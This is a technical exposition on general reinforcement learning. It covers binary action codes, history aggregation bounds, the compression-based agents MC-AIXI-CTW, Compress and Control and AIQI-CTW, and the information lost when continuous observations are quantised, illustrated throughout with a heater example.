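Suppose the heater has four settings: off (00), low (01), medium (10) and high (11). The last reading was 011, which means 15 to 20 °C. The agent outputs 1, and the buffer returns 011 again with no reward. The agent then outputs 0, the heater switches to medium, and the agent receives the new reading and its reward. If the number of actions isn't a power of two, the spare codewords can stand for existing actions. Five actions need three bits, and the three spare codewords can all stand for the fifth action.

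Each action now takes $d$ steps, so the agent needs a milder discount per step. Majeed and Hutter use

$$\lambda = \gamma^{1/d},$$

which makes the discount over a whole action $\lambda^d = \gamma$, as before. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and eight bits per action, $\lambda$ is about 0.9987.

The binary encoding only works if all codewords have the same length. A compressor would give common actions shorter codewords, but if rewards are discounted per bit, a longer codeword would delay an action's reward and make the action look worse than it is. The encoding also assumes that the environment stays unchanged while the agent outputs the bits of its action, but a real room can change during that time.

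### Why near-optimal policies carry over

A policy that chooses bits also determines a policy that chooses actions, because the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its bits. Conversely, the chain rule splits any policy over actions into choices of single bits.

Starting with an empty buffer, the real rewards arrive with bits $d$, $2d$, $3d$ and so on, and every other reward is 0. Their discount weights are $\lambda^{d-1}$, $\lambda^{2d-1}$, $\lambda^{3d-1}$, …, which equal $\lambda^{d-1}$ times $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ For every policy, therefore,

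$$V_{\text{bits}} = \lambda^{d-1}\, V_{\text{actions}}$$

The best achievable values have the same ratio, and so do the gaps between a policy's value and the best value. This gives the theorem that a policy within $\lambda^{d-1}\varepsilon$ of the best value in the binary version is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in the original environment. In the example with 256 actions, a gap of 0.099 in the binary version guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 in the original.

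If the original environment is an MDP, repeating the last observation breaks the Markov property, because what happens next also depends on the bits already in the buffer. Adding those bits to the dummy observation restores the property. Each original observation then has $|\mathcal{A}| - 1$ versions, which is three for the four-setting heater and 255 for an agent with 256 actions.

### Grouping histories by their action values

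Majeed and Hutter use binary actions mainly to limit how many situations an agent must distinguish. Histories never repeat, so an agent has to treat some of them as equivalent. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) groups them by their optimal action values. The value $Q^*(h,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and acts optimally from then on. Hutter divides the range of possible values into cells of width $\eta$ and puts two histories in the same group if, for every action, their values fall in the same cell. Two weeks of heater readings that look completely different may belong to the same group if "on" has a value of about 41 and "off" a value of about 37 after both.

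The groups don't usually form an MDP, since the next group may depend on more than the current group and action. But Hutter builds an MDP from them by averaging the probabilities of the next group and reward over the histories in each group. He proves that the best policy for this surrogate MDP, applied to the original environment, loses at most $2\eta/(1-\gamma)^2$, however the average weights the histories. The bound holds because all histories in a group have nearly the same action values, so their average is nearly right for each history.

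These values are plain discounted sums, without the factor $1-\gamma$ that kept returns between 0 and 1. With rewards in $[0,1]$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ they range from 0 to 100, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is a thousandth of the maximum. To guarantee a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, the cells must have width $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/2$, and the number of groups is at most

$$|\mathcal{S}| \le \left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

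This bound holds for every environment, whatever the number of possible observations, but it grows exponentially with the number of actions. For the values above, each action needs 20 million cells, so 256 actions give $(2\times10^7)^{256}$, or about $10^{1869}$, groups.

In the binary version, the agent never has more than two choices, so the exponent falls from 256 to 2. The cells have to be finer because $\lambda$ is closer to 1 than $\gamma$ is, and each choice now needs about $10^{10}$ of them. If $n$ stands for $\log_2|\mathcal{A}| + 1 - \gamma$, rounded up to a whole number, the bound becomes

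$$|\mathcal{S}| \le \frac{4}{(\gamma\varepsilon)^2}\left(\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\right)^6$$

For 256 actions, $n$ is 9 and the bound is about $2\times10^{20}$. Half of that comes from rounding 8.01 up to 9.

Part of this improvement is possible because the original grouping is wasteful. It records the values of all 256 actions, although the agent only needs to know which one to take. A coarser grouping could record just the best value and the best action, but Jan Leike found a counterexample in which the surrogate MDP then leads to bad choices. Majeed and Hutter (2021), in *Reducing Planning Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Abstractions*, fix the coarser grouping by also recording which actions are nearly optimal, which prevents the surrogate from leading to bad choices. They call the original bound "very loose". The table shows what the formulas give for 256 actions,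 $\gamma = 0.99$ and a loss of at most 0.1.

| What the grouping records | Whole actions | Bit by bit |
|---|---|---|
| Value of every action | $10^{1869}$ | $2\times10^{20}$ |
| Best value, best action, set of nearly optimal actions | $6\times10^{86}$ | $8\times10^{10}$ |

A table listing the bit to output for each group would take about 27 exabytes for $2\times10^{20}$ groups and 10 gigabytes for $8\times10^{10}$. It's unknown whether a grouping of similar size exists without the binary code. Majeed and Hutter suspect that one does, because a grouping of bit histories also induces one on ordinary histories.

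All four numbers are existence bounds. They limit how many groups are enough, but an agent can't use them to work out which group its history belongs to. To sort a history, the agent would need the history's optimal action values, and if it knew those, it could take the action with the highest value without sorting anything. Hutter concedes this and suggests that an agent could search a large class of candidate groupings without requiring the groups to form an MDP. But the agent can't judge a grouping by solving the surrogate MDP, because even a grouping that puts all histories into one state has a consistent solution. Hutter only sketches a learning algorithm, and Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, likewise offers a collection of ideas for one.

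### What a lossless code still changes

The number of decisions grows with the length of the code. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount weight falls below 1% after 459 actions, which is about 3,670 binary decisions if each action takes eight bits. An exhaustive search through possible futures gets no easier, because eight binary choices lead to the same 256 outcomes as one choice among 256. Majeed and Hutter expect little benefit for some methods that search by sampling futures. They think Q-learning, which updates the value of one choice from the estimated value of the next, might improve significantly when there are many actions, but they didn't test this.

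A code also determines which actions share a prefix. This grouping doesn't affect an optimal planner, which values a first bit by the best action that bit still allows, but it can mislead a learner. Suppose the heater's four settings would currently earn rewards of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1, and the learner still picks its second bit at random.

| Code | Average reward after first bit 0 | Average reward after first bit 1 |
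|---|---|---|
| off 00, low 01, medium 10, high 11 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| off 00, high 01, low 10, medium 11 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

With the natural order, the learner quickly finds that the first bit should be 1. With the other code, it begins to favour low and medium, although high is best. It can recover once it has learned the second bit, but only if it still tries 0 as the first bit often enough. Majeed and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of code may become critical when an agent learns its own grouping.

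In *CANDID DAC* (2024), agents adjust several settings of a running algorithm one after another, starting with the most important so that later choices can take it into account.

Sequence models that control robots face a similar problem. A common code divides the range of each coordinate of a movement into equal bins and writes one token per coordinate. This also rounds the movements, and the code's length and order cause further difficulties. *OAT* (2026) reports that such codes can need hundreds of tokens for a short stretch of movement, which slows training and delays the robot's response. *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) adds that the opening tokens may describe only a few coordinates of the first step. Still, a long code needn't make the robot less successful. In *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), eight steps of a movement with seven coordinates took 56 tokens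 with binning and 8 with learned codes. The binned version succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Robomimic, a robot-manipulation benchmark, comparable with the learned codes.

Recoding percepts can hide a pattern from a predictor with limited memory or computing power. In the heater's code, the first bit of a reading is 0 exactly when the room is below 20 °C. Another one-to-one code could give the four cold readings the codewords with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110) and the four warm readings the codewords with an odd number. If all eight readings are equally likely, any two of the three bits carry no information about whether the room is cold, so a predictor has to combine all three to learn what the first bit alone showed in the heater's code. This matters in practice for agents that predict bit by bit, such as the one Veness and colleagues built.

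### What recoding costs a universal predictor

A universal predictor can undo any computable code. If a program prints the string $x$, adding a program for the code $f$ gives one that prints $f(x)$, so

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on $x$. The same argument with the decoder gives a bound in the other direction. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, concludes that a simple one-to-one recoding changes the weights of the universal prior by at most a constant factor. For a source $\mu$ that produces the string, the bound on total squared error rises by at most about $\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}K(f)$, however long the string gets.

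Some familiar priors are much more sensitive to the choice of symbols. Suppose someone records ravens as black or not black and considers every proportion of black ravens equally likely. The probability that the first raven is black is then 1/2. If they record black, white or coloured instead, and consider every combination of proportions equally likely, the probability falls to 1/3. Hutter shows that the universal prior also changes by at most a constant factor when a simple rule merges several possibilities into one. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this kind of invariance highly desirable and seemingly difficult to achieve.

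The constant is small for simple codes, such as numbering the actions in their natural order. But there are 256! ways to assign eight-bit codewords to 256 actions, and specifying a typical one takes about 1,684 bits. Such a code can raise the bound on total squared error by about 584, so on short strings the choice of code can matter as much as the choice of universal machine.

A change of code can create a 20-bit difference in program length, which can be enough to keep AIXI from exploring, so the agent may never recover. The equivalence theorem still holds, because it compares policies in one fixed environment. It also applies to AIXI's mixture if the designer builds the mixture over whole actions and then puts the buffer in front of it. If the designer instead builds a new mixture from short programs that read and write the coded bits, the environments get different weights, and the best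 policy may change.

### Actions from a continuous range

The equivalence theorem requires a finite set of actions. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* suggests handling continuous actions by writing each one as a binary expansion and stopping at some precision $\delta$. A valve that can open to any degree between 0 and 1 needs 10 bits for a precision of about a thousandth and 20 bits for a millionth. Because each halving of $\delta$ adds only one bit, the bound on the number of groups depends only logarithmically on $\delta$. But most real numbers have infinite binary expansions, so many valve positions share the same first 10 bits and the code is no longer one-to-one. The method is therefore approximate, and the theorem guarantees near-optimal performance only relative to policies that use the truncated actions.

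## A working agent built on compression: MC-AIXI-CTW

No computer can calculate AIXI's mixture of all programs, and its search through every possible future takes too long beyond a few steps. In 2011 Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that keeps the structure of AIXI's formula but runs on an ordinary workstation. It predicts with context tree weighting (CTW), a data-compression method from the 1990s that exactly computes a mixture of a large but limited class of models. It plans by sampling possible futures at random, the "Monte Carlo" (MC) in its name.

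### Predicting a bit from counts

The smallest component is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator, which predicts a bit from two counts. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones,

$$P(\text{next bit is } 1) = \frac{b + \tfrac12}{a + b + 1}$$

This amounts to starting the counts at half a zero and half a one. With no data, the estimated probability that the next bit is a one is 1/2, and after three zeros and a one it is $1.5/5 = 0.3$. Neither symbol's probability ever reaches 0, so the code length for the next symbol is always finite. The string 0001 gets probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac56 \cdot \tfrac18 = \tfrac{5}{128}$, and so does any reordering of it, because the probability of a string depends only on its counts of zeros and ones.

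For the same reason, the KT estimator alone can't learn that 01010101 alternates. It needs separate counts for separate contexts, and a prediction suffix tree provides them. The tree branches first on the most recent bit, then on the one before, and so on until it reaches a leaf with its own KT counts. Some branches can be longer than others. For the alternating string, a tree that branches only on the most recent bit is enough.

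### Mixing every tree at once

The agent doesn't know which tree fits its environment, so CTW mixes all trees up to some maximum depth $D$. Each tree's weight is $2^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. Small trees therefore get more weight, much as short programs do in AIXI. There are 2 trees of depth at most 1, 26 of depth at most 3 and 458,330 of depth at most 5, so listing them all soon becomes infeasible.

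CTW gets the exact sum without a list. It keeps KT counts at every node $n$ for the bits that arrived in that node's context. If $P_{\text{KT}}^{n}$ is the probability those counts give to the bits, the weighted probability of the node is

$$P_w^{n} = \begin{cases} P_{\text{KT}}^{n} & \text{at depth } D \\[2pt] \tfrac12 P_{\text{KT}}^{n} + \tfrac12\, P_w^{n0}\, P_w^{n1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

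where $n0$ and $n1$ are the node's two children. The first term covers trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers trees that split there. After a split, any left subtree can go with any right subtree, so multiplying the two sums accounts for every pair. The value at the root is the weighted sum over all trees. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, which is 97 nodes for $D = 96$.

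For example, let $D = 1$, and suppose the string 01010101 follows an initial 1. The root's counts are four zeros and four ones, which give a KT probability of about 0.0011. Each bit is the opposite of the one before it, so each child has four identical bits and a KT probability of 0.273. The product of the two children's probabilities is 0.0748. The mixture gives the string half the sum of 0.0011 and 0.0748, or 0.038, which is a log-loss of 4.7 bits for eight symbols. The tree that splits now has 98.6% of the weight, and the probability that the next bit is 0 is 0.89.

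### From strings to percepts

CTW was a method for plain strings, and Veness and colleagues made two changes to use it in an agent. First, action bits enter the context but never change the counts, so actions are inputs, as in AIXI.

Second, each percept bit gets its own tree. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), an earlier version of the work, used a single tree for all percept bits, which therefore had to learn the layout of the string. Separate trees avoid this. The tree for the $i$-th bit uses the previous $D + i - 1$ bits as context, including the earlier bits of the same percept. The agent performed as well with separate trees as with one, and slightly better on some problems.

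The heater from earlier needs four trees, three for the reading and one for the reward. The reward is 1 exactly when the reading is 100, and the fourth tree can express this with four leaves because the reading comes immediately before the reward. Over 1,000 steps, learning the rule adds at most about 27 bits of log-loss. Of these, 7 come from the tree's prior weight and about 20 from learning the counts at its leaves.

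Veness and colleagues prove that the total expected squared error grows only logarithmically with the number of steps if the next percept depends on a fixed number of recent steps, the rules never change, and the context is long enough to cover those steps.

### Sampling the future

Planning uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search called ρUCT. It builds a tree of possible futures, separate from the context trees, whose root is the current history. Each simulation runs as follows:

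1. At a history already in the search tree, the agent picks an action by the rule below.
2. CTW generates a percept at random, one bit at a time, and updates its counts as if the percept were real.
3. These two steps repeat until the simulation reaches a history that it hasn't tried before. From there the agent picks actions at random up to the horizon.
4. The total reward enters the average at every node on the path.
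5. CTW reverses its updates, and the next simulation starts from the root.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The rule in step 1 tries every action once and then chooses the one with the highest

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average return after action $a$, $m$ is the number of steps left, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards, and $T$ is the number of visits. Suppose $C = 1$, "on" has a scaled average of 0.6 after eight visits, and "off" has 0.5 after two. The scores are 1.14 for "on" and 1.57 for "off", so the next simulation tries "off". The search tries actions that look poor less often but never stops trying them.

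One test problem, a 16-cell grid, has four actions and two possible percepts per step, so a full search over 12 steps would cover $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, futures. The agent came close to optimal play with 500 simulations. As the number of simulations grows, its estimates converge to the expectimax values for the CTW mixture.

Because CTW also learns from simulated percepts, the search can in principle account for the value of information, as AIXI does. But the agent looked ahead only 2 to 12 steps, so its search gave no value to information that would become useful only after that. Veness and colleagues therefore added random exploration, which decreased over time. In Pac-Man the agent still acted at random 37% of the time after 100,000 steps.

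### Results on nine small problems

The table gives the number of bits for the action, observation and reward in each problem, and how many past steps fit into the context (the depth $D$ divided by the bits per step). The last two columns show what the agent needed for near-optimal play on a workstation with two quad-core processors.

| Problem | Bits per step | Steps in context | Steps of experience | Search time per action |
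|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 1 + 1 + 1 | 10.7 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 2 + 4 + 5 | 8.7 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 2 + 2 + 7 | 8.7 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 2 + 3 + 8 | 7.4 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 2 + 1 + 1 | 24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4 + 18 + 3 | 2.6 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 2 + 2 + 2 | 5.3 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
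| Kuhn poker | 1 + 4 + 3 | 5.3 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |
| Pac-Man, partly hidden | 2 + 16 + 8 | 3.7 | – | – |

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with three cards in which each player can only bet or pass. The agent's opponent played an equilibrium strategy, against which the best possible average is 1/18 of a chip per round. The game is small, but the agent needed five million steps to reach that average.

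Veness and colleagues compared the agent with U-Tree, which grows a tree of states by statistical tests, and Active-LZ, which builds on Lempel–Ziv compression. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both on the first eight problems. Active-LZ learned much more slowly and couldn't handle tic-tac-toe, because it has to go through all possible percepts at every step. U-Tree did well on most problems, but its tests became too slow for long runs. Veness and colleagues wrote their own version of U-Tree because no reference program was available. They measured all scores in separate runs with exploration switched off, so the scores show what the agents had learned but don't count the reward lost while learning.

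Prediction seems to have mattered more than planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced ρUCT with a simpler planner that compares first actions and plays randomly afterwards, the average reward barely changed on six of the eight problems. On the other two, it fell from 0.25 to 0.20 in rock-paper-scissors and from 3.97 to −0.97 in extended tiger, where the agent has to listen for the tiger while sitting, then stand up before opening a door.

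Pac-Man was the hardest test, with about $10^{60}$ underlying states. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, and it was still improving with more experience and more simulations. It didn't learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its context covered fewer than four past steps and its search looked only four steps ahead, so in such a corridor it probably had no information to guide its moves.

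### What a suffix tree can't express

A suffix tree has no memory beyond its context. With a context of $D = 96$ bits and five bits per step, a heater agent would remember 19 steps. If a step lasts a minute, it couldn't distinguish a radiator that had been on for an hour from one on for twenty minutes, unless the readings from those 19 steps differed.

Information inside the context can also take a lot of experience to use. A tree whose predictions depend on the bit $k$ places back must also branch on every bit in between. If those bits vary freely, it needs $2^k$ leaves, about a million for $k = 20$, and each leaf learns its counts from scratch, even when its context is similar to another leaf's. Veness and colleagues concede that an environment that needs a large tree would take a prohibitive amount of experience to learn, and that the agent cannot handle real images or audio.

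This makes the choice of observation bits part of the solution. Suppose that whether the next heater reading is below 20 °C depends only on the action and on whether the last reading was below 20 °C. With three-bit readings, a tree needs 16 leaves to express this rule because it has to branch on reading bits that make no difference. With a one-bit sensor that reports only warm or cold, the tree needs 6 leaves.

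In Pac-Man the designers did much more of this work. Four of the 16 observation bits encode adjacent walls, four encode ghosts in a direct line of sight, and four do the same for food. Three more show whether food lies within 2, 3 or 4 squares, and the last shows whether a power pill is active. A full map of the 17 × 17 maze at three bits per square would take 867 bits, nine times the agent's whole context. The partial view hides the maze, and Veness and colleagues describe it as a handicap, but it also removes nearly everything irrelevant. An agent with the full map would probably have learned far less.

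### A compressor as a value estimator

MC-AIXI-CTW has to predict whole percepts to simulate the future, and small errors build up over a long simulation. Veness, Bellemare and colleagues (2014), in *Compress and Control*, avoid simulation by using a compressor to estimate the value of an action directly. Their method keeps a separate compressor for each pair of an action and a return, where the return is the sum of rewards over the next $m$ steps. Once those steps have passed, the return is known, and the state in which the agent acted goes to the matching compressor. Bayes' rule then gives

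$$P(z \mid s, a) = \frac{P(s \mid z, a)\,P(z \mid a)}{\sum_{z'} P(s \mid z', a)\,P(z' \mid a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_z z\,P(z \mid s,a),$$

where $P(s \mid z, a)$ is $2^{-\ell}$ for a code length of $\ell$ bits, as before.

For example, suppose an action has led to returns of 0 and 1 equally often. The current screen takes 40 bits with the compressor for return 1 and 43 bits with the one for return 0. A return of 1 is then $2^3 = 8$ times as likely as a return of 0, and the action's value is 8/9.

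Unlike the Decision Transformer, this method averages over all returns, so it doesn't mistake a lucky outcome for the result of a good action. In the earlier example, it would value the gamble at 1 and choose the safe return of 5.

The estimates converge to the true values if the environment is an MDP that keeps revisiting all its states, the compressors' probabilities converge, and the policy stays fixed. An agent that improves its policy violates the last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the Atari experiments, but the method still worked in them. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, agents with a Lempel–Ziv compressor averaged −0.09 at the end of training, about even with the computer opponent. Agents with a more sophisticated relative of CTW learned near-optimal play.

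The best agent that used the same CTW relative to plan by simulation never scored above −14 in Pong and did no better than random play in two other games, although it used far more computation. A model can therefore compress well enough to tell good screens from bad ones but still simulate future screens too poorly for planning. Evaluating screens this way is practical for only a narrow range of problems, though, because the running time grows with the number of possible returns. Pong has few, but discounting can make their number grow exponentially with the horizon.

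Kim and Lee combined CTW with direct value prediction again in 2026. Their agent AIQI-CTW inserts rounded returns into the history as extra symbols, predicts the next return for each action, and usually takes the action with the highest expected return. A return over $H$ steps is known only after $H$ steps, so the agent rotates between $H$ predictors, each of which receives a return only every $H$ steps. On rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, AIQI-CTW earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same computing time.

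That comparison favours the new agent. Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 steps to save time and cut its simulations on the grid to 40 per action. The 2011 version needed five million steps for Kuhn poker. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with much more computation. Still, the experiments show that planning with a CTW model takes a lot of computation for problems this small.

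### Questions in place of recent bits

Veness and colleagues suggested in 2011 that the context trees could branch on any yes-or-no question about the history, not just on the most recent bits, and the CTW recursion would still work. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). Its designers write the questions in a formal logic, which lets them add background knowledge through questions such as "has the infection rate risen over the last $N$ steps?" The agent then selects the questions that best predict rewards.

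The main test was a simulated epidemic on a network of 1,133 people. At each step the agent could do nothing, or vaccinate or quarantine some of the best-connected people. It observed a positive, negative or missing test for each person, about 1,800 bits in total, far more than a 96-bit context can hold. It chose mostly questions about infection rates and how they were changing from a set of 1,489. It learned to quarantine almost constantly when vaccines were weak and mostly vaccinated when they were strong. Two older methods given the same questions failed to improve.

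The agent also kept vaccinating people who were already fully immune, which carried a penalty and had no benefit. None of the 1,489 questions gave it enough information to detect that they were immune. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced their selection method with a standard one, the agent stopped learning. They call the results strong evidence that AIXI can eventually lead to useful agents, but the results depend heavily on which questions people write and how the program selects them.

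### Compared with deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, often directly from images. None of the four papers compares its agent with such a network under equal conditions. *Compress and Control* lists scores for DQN, an early deep method for Atari games, but only as an illustration, because DQN was trained differently. The other three compare their agents with decision-tree methods, Active-LZ or MC-AIXI-CTW itself.

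The difference in scale is still obvious. Gato, which learned by imitation, handled images, text and robot controls with one network, while Kim and Lee still test on problems from the 2011 set. Unlike a context tree, a network can learn its own features and apply them to similar inputs. CTW, in turn, computes its mixture exactly, learns from a single stream of experience, and takes no longer to update after a million steps than after ten. But its guarantees hold only when the relevant history fits into the context, and someone has to choose an encoding that makes it fit.

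Yang-Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was still an open problem whether a good practical approximation of AIXI is possible. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) calls practical approximations a key area of interest and cites the 2011 agent as its example.

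## What is lost when continuous observations are rounded

A code with finitely many symbols can't represent every temperature exactly. The heater's sensor reports only which 5 °C bin the temperature is in. That was enough when the occupant wanted the room between 20 and 25 °C. If the occupant now wants 21 °C, the agent should heat the room at 20 °C and not at 24 °C, but it gets the reading 100 in both cases.

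The function that turns the temperature into a reading is a quantiser. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, define a quantiser by the cells that divide up the possible values and a representative value for each cell. The heater's cells are its bins, and the natural representatives are their midpoints, so 20 °C and 24 °C both become 22.5 °C. The two outermost cells also cover temperatures below 0 °C and above 40 °C, where the error has no limit.

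Rounding can reduce an agent's accuracy, its information about a hidden state, and its reward. These losses need separate measures, because a change to the sensor can reduce one without changing another.

### Accuracy and the number of bits

The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error. If the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a bin of width $\Delta$, the mean squared distance from the midpoint is

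$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\int_{-\Delta/2}^{\Delta/2} u^2\,du = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}$$

Rounding temperatures to the midpoint of a bin of width w gives a mean squared error of w²/12 if they are uniformly distributed within the bin. For 5 °C bins, this is about 2.08 °C², so the typical (root-mean-square) error is about 1.44 °C. The formula is approximately right for any smooth distribution if the bins are narrow enough for the density to be nearly constant within each one. Halving the bin width divides the mean squared error by four.

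Narrower bins take more bits. If the temperature $X$ has density $f$, a narrow bin around $x$ has probability of about $f(x)\Delta$, and its ideal code length is $-\log_2 f(x) - \log_2 \Delta$. The average code length, called the entropy of the reading, is therefore

$$H(Q(X)) \approx h(X) - \log_2 \Delta, \qquad h(X) = -\int f(x)\log_2 f(x)\,dx$$

Each halving of $\Delta$ adds one bit, so the number of bits grows without limit as $\Delta$ approaches zero. If all temperatures from 0 to 40 °C are equally likely and the bins are 5 °C wide, the formula gives $\log_2 40 - \log_2 5 = 3$ bits, the length of the heater's code. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a standard deviation of 3 °C, bins of 1 °C take 3.63 bits on average and bins of half a degree take 4.63. Dębowski (2022), in *Universal Densities Exist for Every Finite Reference Measure*, describes an estimator by Feutrill and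 Roughan that estimates the entropy of the binned data and adds $\log \Delta$ to get $h$. On Gaussian processes with long memory, its results were close to the true value even with $\Delta = 1$.

Information theory also sets a limit for any code, however clever. The rate–distortion function $R(D)$ is the smallest number of bits per reading that keeps the mean squared error at or below $D$, even if the code handles long blocks of readings together. For independent Gaussian readings with variance $\sigma^2$,

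$$R(D) = \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad \text{for } 0 < D \le \sigma^2$$

For larger $D$ the rate is zero, because always guessing the mean is accurate enough. In the example with 1 °C bins, $D$ is 1/12 and the limit is 3.38 bits, so plain rounding followed by an ideal code uses about a quarter of a bit more than necessary. As the bins get finer, this gap tends to $\tfrac12\log_2(\pi e/6) \approx 0.25$ bits, whatever the variance. Koch and Vazquez-Vilar (2018), in *A Rigorous Approach to High-Resolution Entropy-Constrained Vector Quantization*, derive a lower bound on the corresponding gap for quantisers that round several values at once. Better coding can therefore save very little on Gaussian readings, so the choice of which differences the sensor keeps matters more.

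Gray and Neuhoff point out that rounding error depends on the signal, although engineers often treat it as random noise, which would average out over many readings. In a room that stays at 24 °C, the midpoint is 1.5 °C too low every time, so averaging a thousand readings does not reduce the error. Adding noise before rounding, a technique called dithering, can help. Suppose the sensor first adds a random amount between −2.5 and 2.5 °C. At 24 °C, 30% of the readings then have the midpoint 27.5 °C and the rest have 22.5 °C, which averages out to 24 °C. The average of 100 such readings is typically off by about 0.2 °C. However, this dither doubles the mean squared error of a single reading on average.

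### Information about the state, and reward

To compare the three losses, suppose the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 25 °C. The agent earns 1 for heating a room below 21 °C or for leaving a warmer one alone, and 0 otherwise. The hidden state $S$ is whether the room is below 21 °C. The mutual information $I(S;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which a reading $Y$ reduces the log-loss on $S$. The exact temperature determines $S$, so it provides the maximum, 0.97 bits.

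| Bin edges between 15 and 25 °C | Typical error | Information about $S$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.44 °C | 0.61 bits | 0.90 |
| 17.5, 20 and 22.5 | 0.72 °C | 0.73 bits | 0.90 |
| 21 | 1.53 °C | 0.97 bits | 1.00 |

Halving the width of the bins halves the rounding error and adds some information, but the reward stays the same. With either set of bins, the agent does best to leave the room unheated between 20 and 21 °C, which is a mistake 10% of the time. Moving the single bin edge from 20 to 21 °C slightly increases the rounding error but eliminates the losses of information and reward.

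*Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing* (2008) studies a related design problem, in which several sensors round their signals and a central computer then calculates a function of them. It reports that quantisers designed for that function can greatly outperform those designed without regard to it, if the function and the signals are smooth enough. Hutter's grouping of histories by their action values takes this idea further by ignoring accuracy and keeping only what matters for choosing actions.

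No rounding rule can add information. If $Y$ is computed from $X$ alone, the data-processing inequality states that

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;X)$$

The information that $X$ and $Y$ together provide about $S$ equals $I(S;X)$, because $Y$ adds nothing once $X$ is known. It also equals $I(S;Y)$ plus whatever $X$ adds once $Y$ is known, which can't be negative, so $I(S;Y)$ can't exceed $I(S;X)$. In the first row of the table, $X$ adds 0.36 bits to what $Y$ provides, all from temperatures between 20 and 25 °C.

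Rounding also never raises the best achievable expected reward, because an agent that sees the exact temperature could round it and then follow any policy open to an agent with the rounded reading. But an agent that still has to learn may do better with a coarser sensor. In the earlier context-tree example, the agent had fewer counts to learn with a one-bit sensor.

### Rounding creates a need for memory

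Suppose the room cools by 1 °C per step with the heater off and warms by 1 °C with it on. The exact temperature and the action determine the next temperature, so this is an MDP. If the agent sees only which 5 °C bin the temperature is in, the readings no longer form an MDP. When the reading is 100 (20 to 25 °C) and the heater is off, the next reading is 011 if the temperature is below 21 °C and 100 otherwise. An agent that knows only the latest reading, and considers every temperature in the bin equally likely, gives 011 a probability of 1/5.

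The agent can use earlier readings to narrow down the temperature within a bin. Suppose the heater has been off and the reading has just changed from 101 to 100. The room was at 25 °C or more one step ago and has cooled by 1 °C, so it's now between 24 and 25 °C. If the heater stays off, the next four readings will be 100 and the fifth will be 011. After three more steps with the heater off, the room is between 21 and 22 °C, and the agent can hold it there by alternating the heater on and off. Knowing when the reading changed and counting the steps since then narrows the range from 5 °C to 1 °C. Without that history, the agent would need a sensor with five times as many bins.

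This only works if the agent knows how fast the room cools. If the change at each step also has a random part with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the uncertainty from this source alone reaches 1.5 °C after 25 steps without a crossing, which is about as large as the error of a single fresh reading. An agent that holds the room near 21 °C gets no crossings and slowly loses track of the temperature. It may then be worth letting the room cool to 20 °C on purpose to find out the temperature. In processes that amplify small errors by themselves, control requires a minimum number of bits per step.

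The agent can summarise its history of actions and readings in a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden state. Just after the crossing, the belief is spread evenly from 24 to 25 °C. At each step the agent shifts the belief according to its action, then uses Bayes' rule to remove the temperatures that the new reading rules out. The current belief and action determine the probabilities of the next belief, so beliefs have the Markov property that single readings lack. However, even a room with two possible states has infinitely many possible beliefs.

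### When a finite approximation is good enough

For planning, a computer has to round the beliefs too. In *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost*, Saldi, Yüksel and Linder (2017) consider an agent that updates its belief exactly, replaces it with the nearest belief on a finite grid, and takes the action that is best for that grid point in a finite MDP. They prove that the cost of this policy approaches the lowest achievable cost as the grid becomes finer and covers more of the possible beliefs. They prove a similar result for a finite grid of actions.

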